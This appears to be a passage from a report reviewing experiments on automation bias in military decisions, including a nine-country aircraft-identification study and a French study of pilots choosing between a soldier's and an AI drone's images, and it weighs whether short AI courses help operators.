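### What 9,000 people did with advice about aircraft

The best-known experiment on AI knowledge and military decisions tested members of the public. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States.

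Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft that were partly or wholly obscured, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then saw advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether the advice was right or wrong.

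People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice would have differed from their answers about half the time. If people also changed their answers only when the advice differed, they changed them in about 46% of those rounds.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI on a scale from 0 to 1. They expected people with the least background to distrust AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with the most to fall in between. The table shows how often their statistical model predicts that people would change an answer after advice from an AI.

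| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience (coding, or using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the prediction, and the curve is statistically significant. The differences are modest but larger than the effect of describing the AI as extensively tested, which raised switching by less than two percentage points.

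The curve is less certain at high scores, where there were few participants. Three-quarters of scores were below about 0.31, and only 25 of 9,016 people got both quiz questions completely right. The published coefficients give 16% for the combined measure only at a score of 1, and nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9. At 0.86, the highest score in the study's summary statistics, the same equation gives about 19%, so the best-informed participants probably changed their answers about as often as the least informed.

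The position of the peak is uncertain too. In the raw averages, switching was most common among people with a roughly average background. In the model, which adjusts for age, education and other differences, the peak is at about 0.42, well above the average score of 0.23. A course designer can't tell from these results how much teaching would take a student past the risky part of the curve.

A bigger problem is that changing an answer isn't always overreliance, since the 25% at the peak includes people who correctly abandoned a mistake. Participants also did barely better than chance in practice, averaging 2.65 right out of five when guessing would give 2.5, and people that unskilled should usually defer to a good adviser.

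A smaller analysis in the study's appendix comes closer to measuring discrimination, meaning how well people judge when to follow the AI. It covers cases where people switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. Among people who had done badly in practice, about 50% of these switches were improvements at the lowest levels of AI background, rising to nearly 70% at higher levels. On this measure, those with more background seem to have judged better when to follow the AI, rather than just following it more or less often.

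None of this shows what a course would do, because Horowitz and Kahn measured the background people already had instead of assigning them training. People who code or read about AI may differ from others in ways the analysis didn't adjust for, such as how carefully they approach a puzzle. Also, only a fifth of the combined score came from tested knowledge, which a classroom course would most directly improve. The rest came from familiarity and experience.

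Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for military personnel because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and there was no reason to think they would do it differently from the public. That is doubtful for trained crews, because a radar operator has practised the task for months, works in a team and has learned rules about when to trust the equipment.

### French pilots choosing between a soldier and a drone

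*Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 French military student pilots (average age 24) with 37 pilots and navigators from fighter squadrons (average age 38). All were men. The older group had flown real close air support missions, in which aircraft attack targets near friendly troops.

In each of 64 trials, participants saw two conflicting aerial images of a possible target. One came from a soldier guiding the aircraft from the ground and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. Each source had a stated reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had five seconds to choose an image. The researchers designed the images to be equally plausible, so participants could usefully judge only by the sources and their stated reliability.

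| Stated reliability | Students chose the soldier | Experienced aircrew chose the soldier |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier and AI equal | 60% | 71% |
| Soldier more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| AI more reliable | 37% | 28% |

When the two sources were equally reliable, the experienced aircrew clearly preferred the soldier. The students leaned the same way, but their preference (p = 0.07) and the difference between the two groups (p = 0.08) both narrowly missed statistical significance. The study's abstract states more firmly that experienced aircrew had the stronger preference. The groups did differ significantly when the soldier was the more reliable source.

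Marchand and colleagues had expected the older group to prefer the AI. They cite an earlier experiment in which people at an air base, with an average age of 36, chose an automated aid more often as the risk rose. University students in another experiment showed no clear preference.

The experienced aircrew still chose the AI 72% of the time when it was the more reliable source, compared with 63% for the students. Across all trials where one source was more reliable, the aircrew followed the better source about 80% of the time and the students about 70%, a significant difference. The aircrew therefore seem to have favoured people but also responded better than the students to differences in reliability.

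Their leaning could still lead to more mistakes. If the AI is right 90% of the time and the soldier 70%, someone who chose the soldier in 28% of cases would be right about 84% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who always chose the AI.

Training is one possible reason for the difference. Marchand and colleagues suggest that squadron training and real missions may have made the experienced group's choices more uniform. But that group was also 14 years older on average, and its members had worked with real ground controllers. They may have read "70% reliable" differently for a trained soldier than for an unfamiliar drone.

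The experiment also can't rule out automation bias in the usual sense, because participants chose between two advisers and had no independent way to check either. A Patriot crew in 2003 often had no human adviser, so a preference for human advice would not have helped it question the computer.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed students at the Army and Naval war colleges, mostly mid-career and senior officers, about hypothetical AI-enabled weapons. He reported in 2023 that their trust depended on details such as the weapon's purpose and how closely people supervised it. This is some evidence that officers won't trust just any AI they are given. But the survey measured opinions rather than behaviour, and the officers answered without a deadline or a missile threat to assess. As with Skitka's students, they might act less cautiously than their opinions suggest.

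### Could a short course make things worse?

The nine-country experiment could mean that short courses are dangerous. If people who know a little about AI follow it most, an afternoon of instruction might move complete beginners to the riskiest level of knowledge. They might also feel qualified to judge an aid they still don't understand. The Pakistani trial can't be used to test this idea, because all the doctors in it had been trained in AI.

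On the other reading, beginners need a course because they reject too much good advice. Under the same assumptions as before, someone in the experiment who moved from the bottom of the curve to the peak would accept about 50% of disputed advice instead of 40%. If that person is right 53% of the time alone, and the aid is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated errors, accepting the extra advice would raise their accuracy from about 68% to 71%.

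The same shift would make a skilled operator with a poor aid less accurate. If the operator is right 95% of the time and the aid 80%, accepting 50% of disputed advice instead of 40% would lower accuracy by 1.5 points. A course that makes people follow AI more often may therefore do harm or not, depending on who takes it and which aid they use.

The second reading has slightly better support, because people with more AI background also seemed to be better at choosing when to switch. But it supports basic instruction only as a start. A two-hour class could tell analysts how often their software is right, show them a few of its typical mistakes and explain what information it lacks. It would be a mistake to treat attendance as proof that they can supervise the software in a real operation. The Army once made a similar mistake when it treated a crew's first certification as the end of its training.

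The armed forces could test such a class fairly cheaply with a randomised comparison, which the Pakistani trial lacked. They already train people in groups, so they could choose at random which groups take the class first. Repeating the test after a software update would show whether analysts needed another class.
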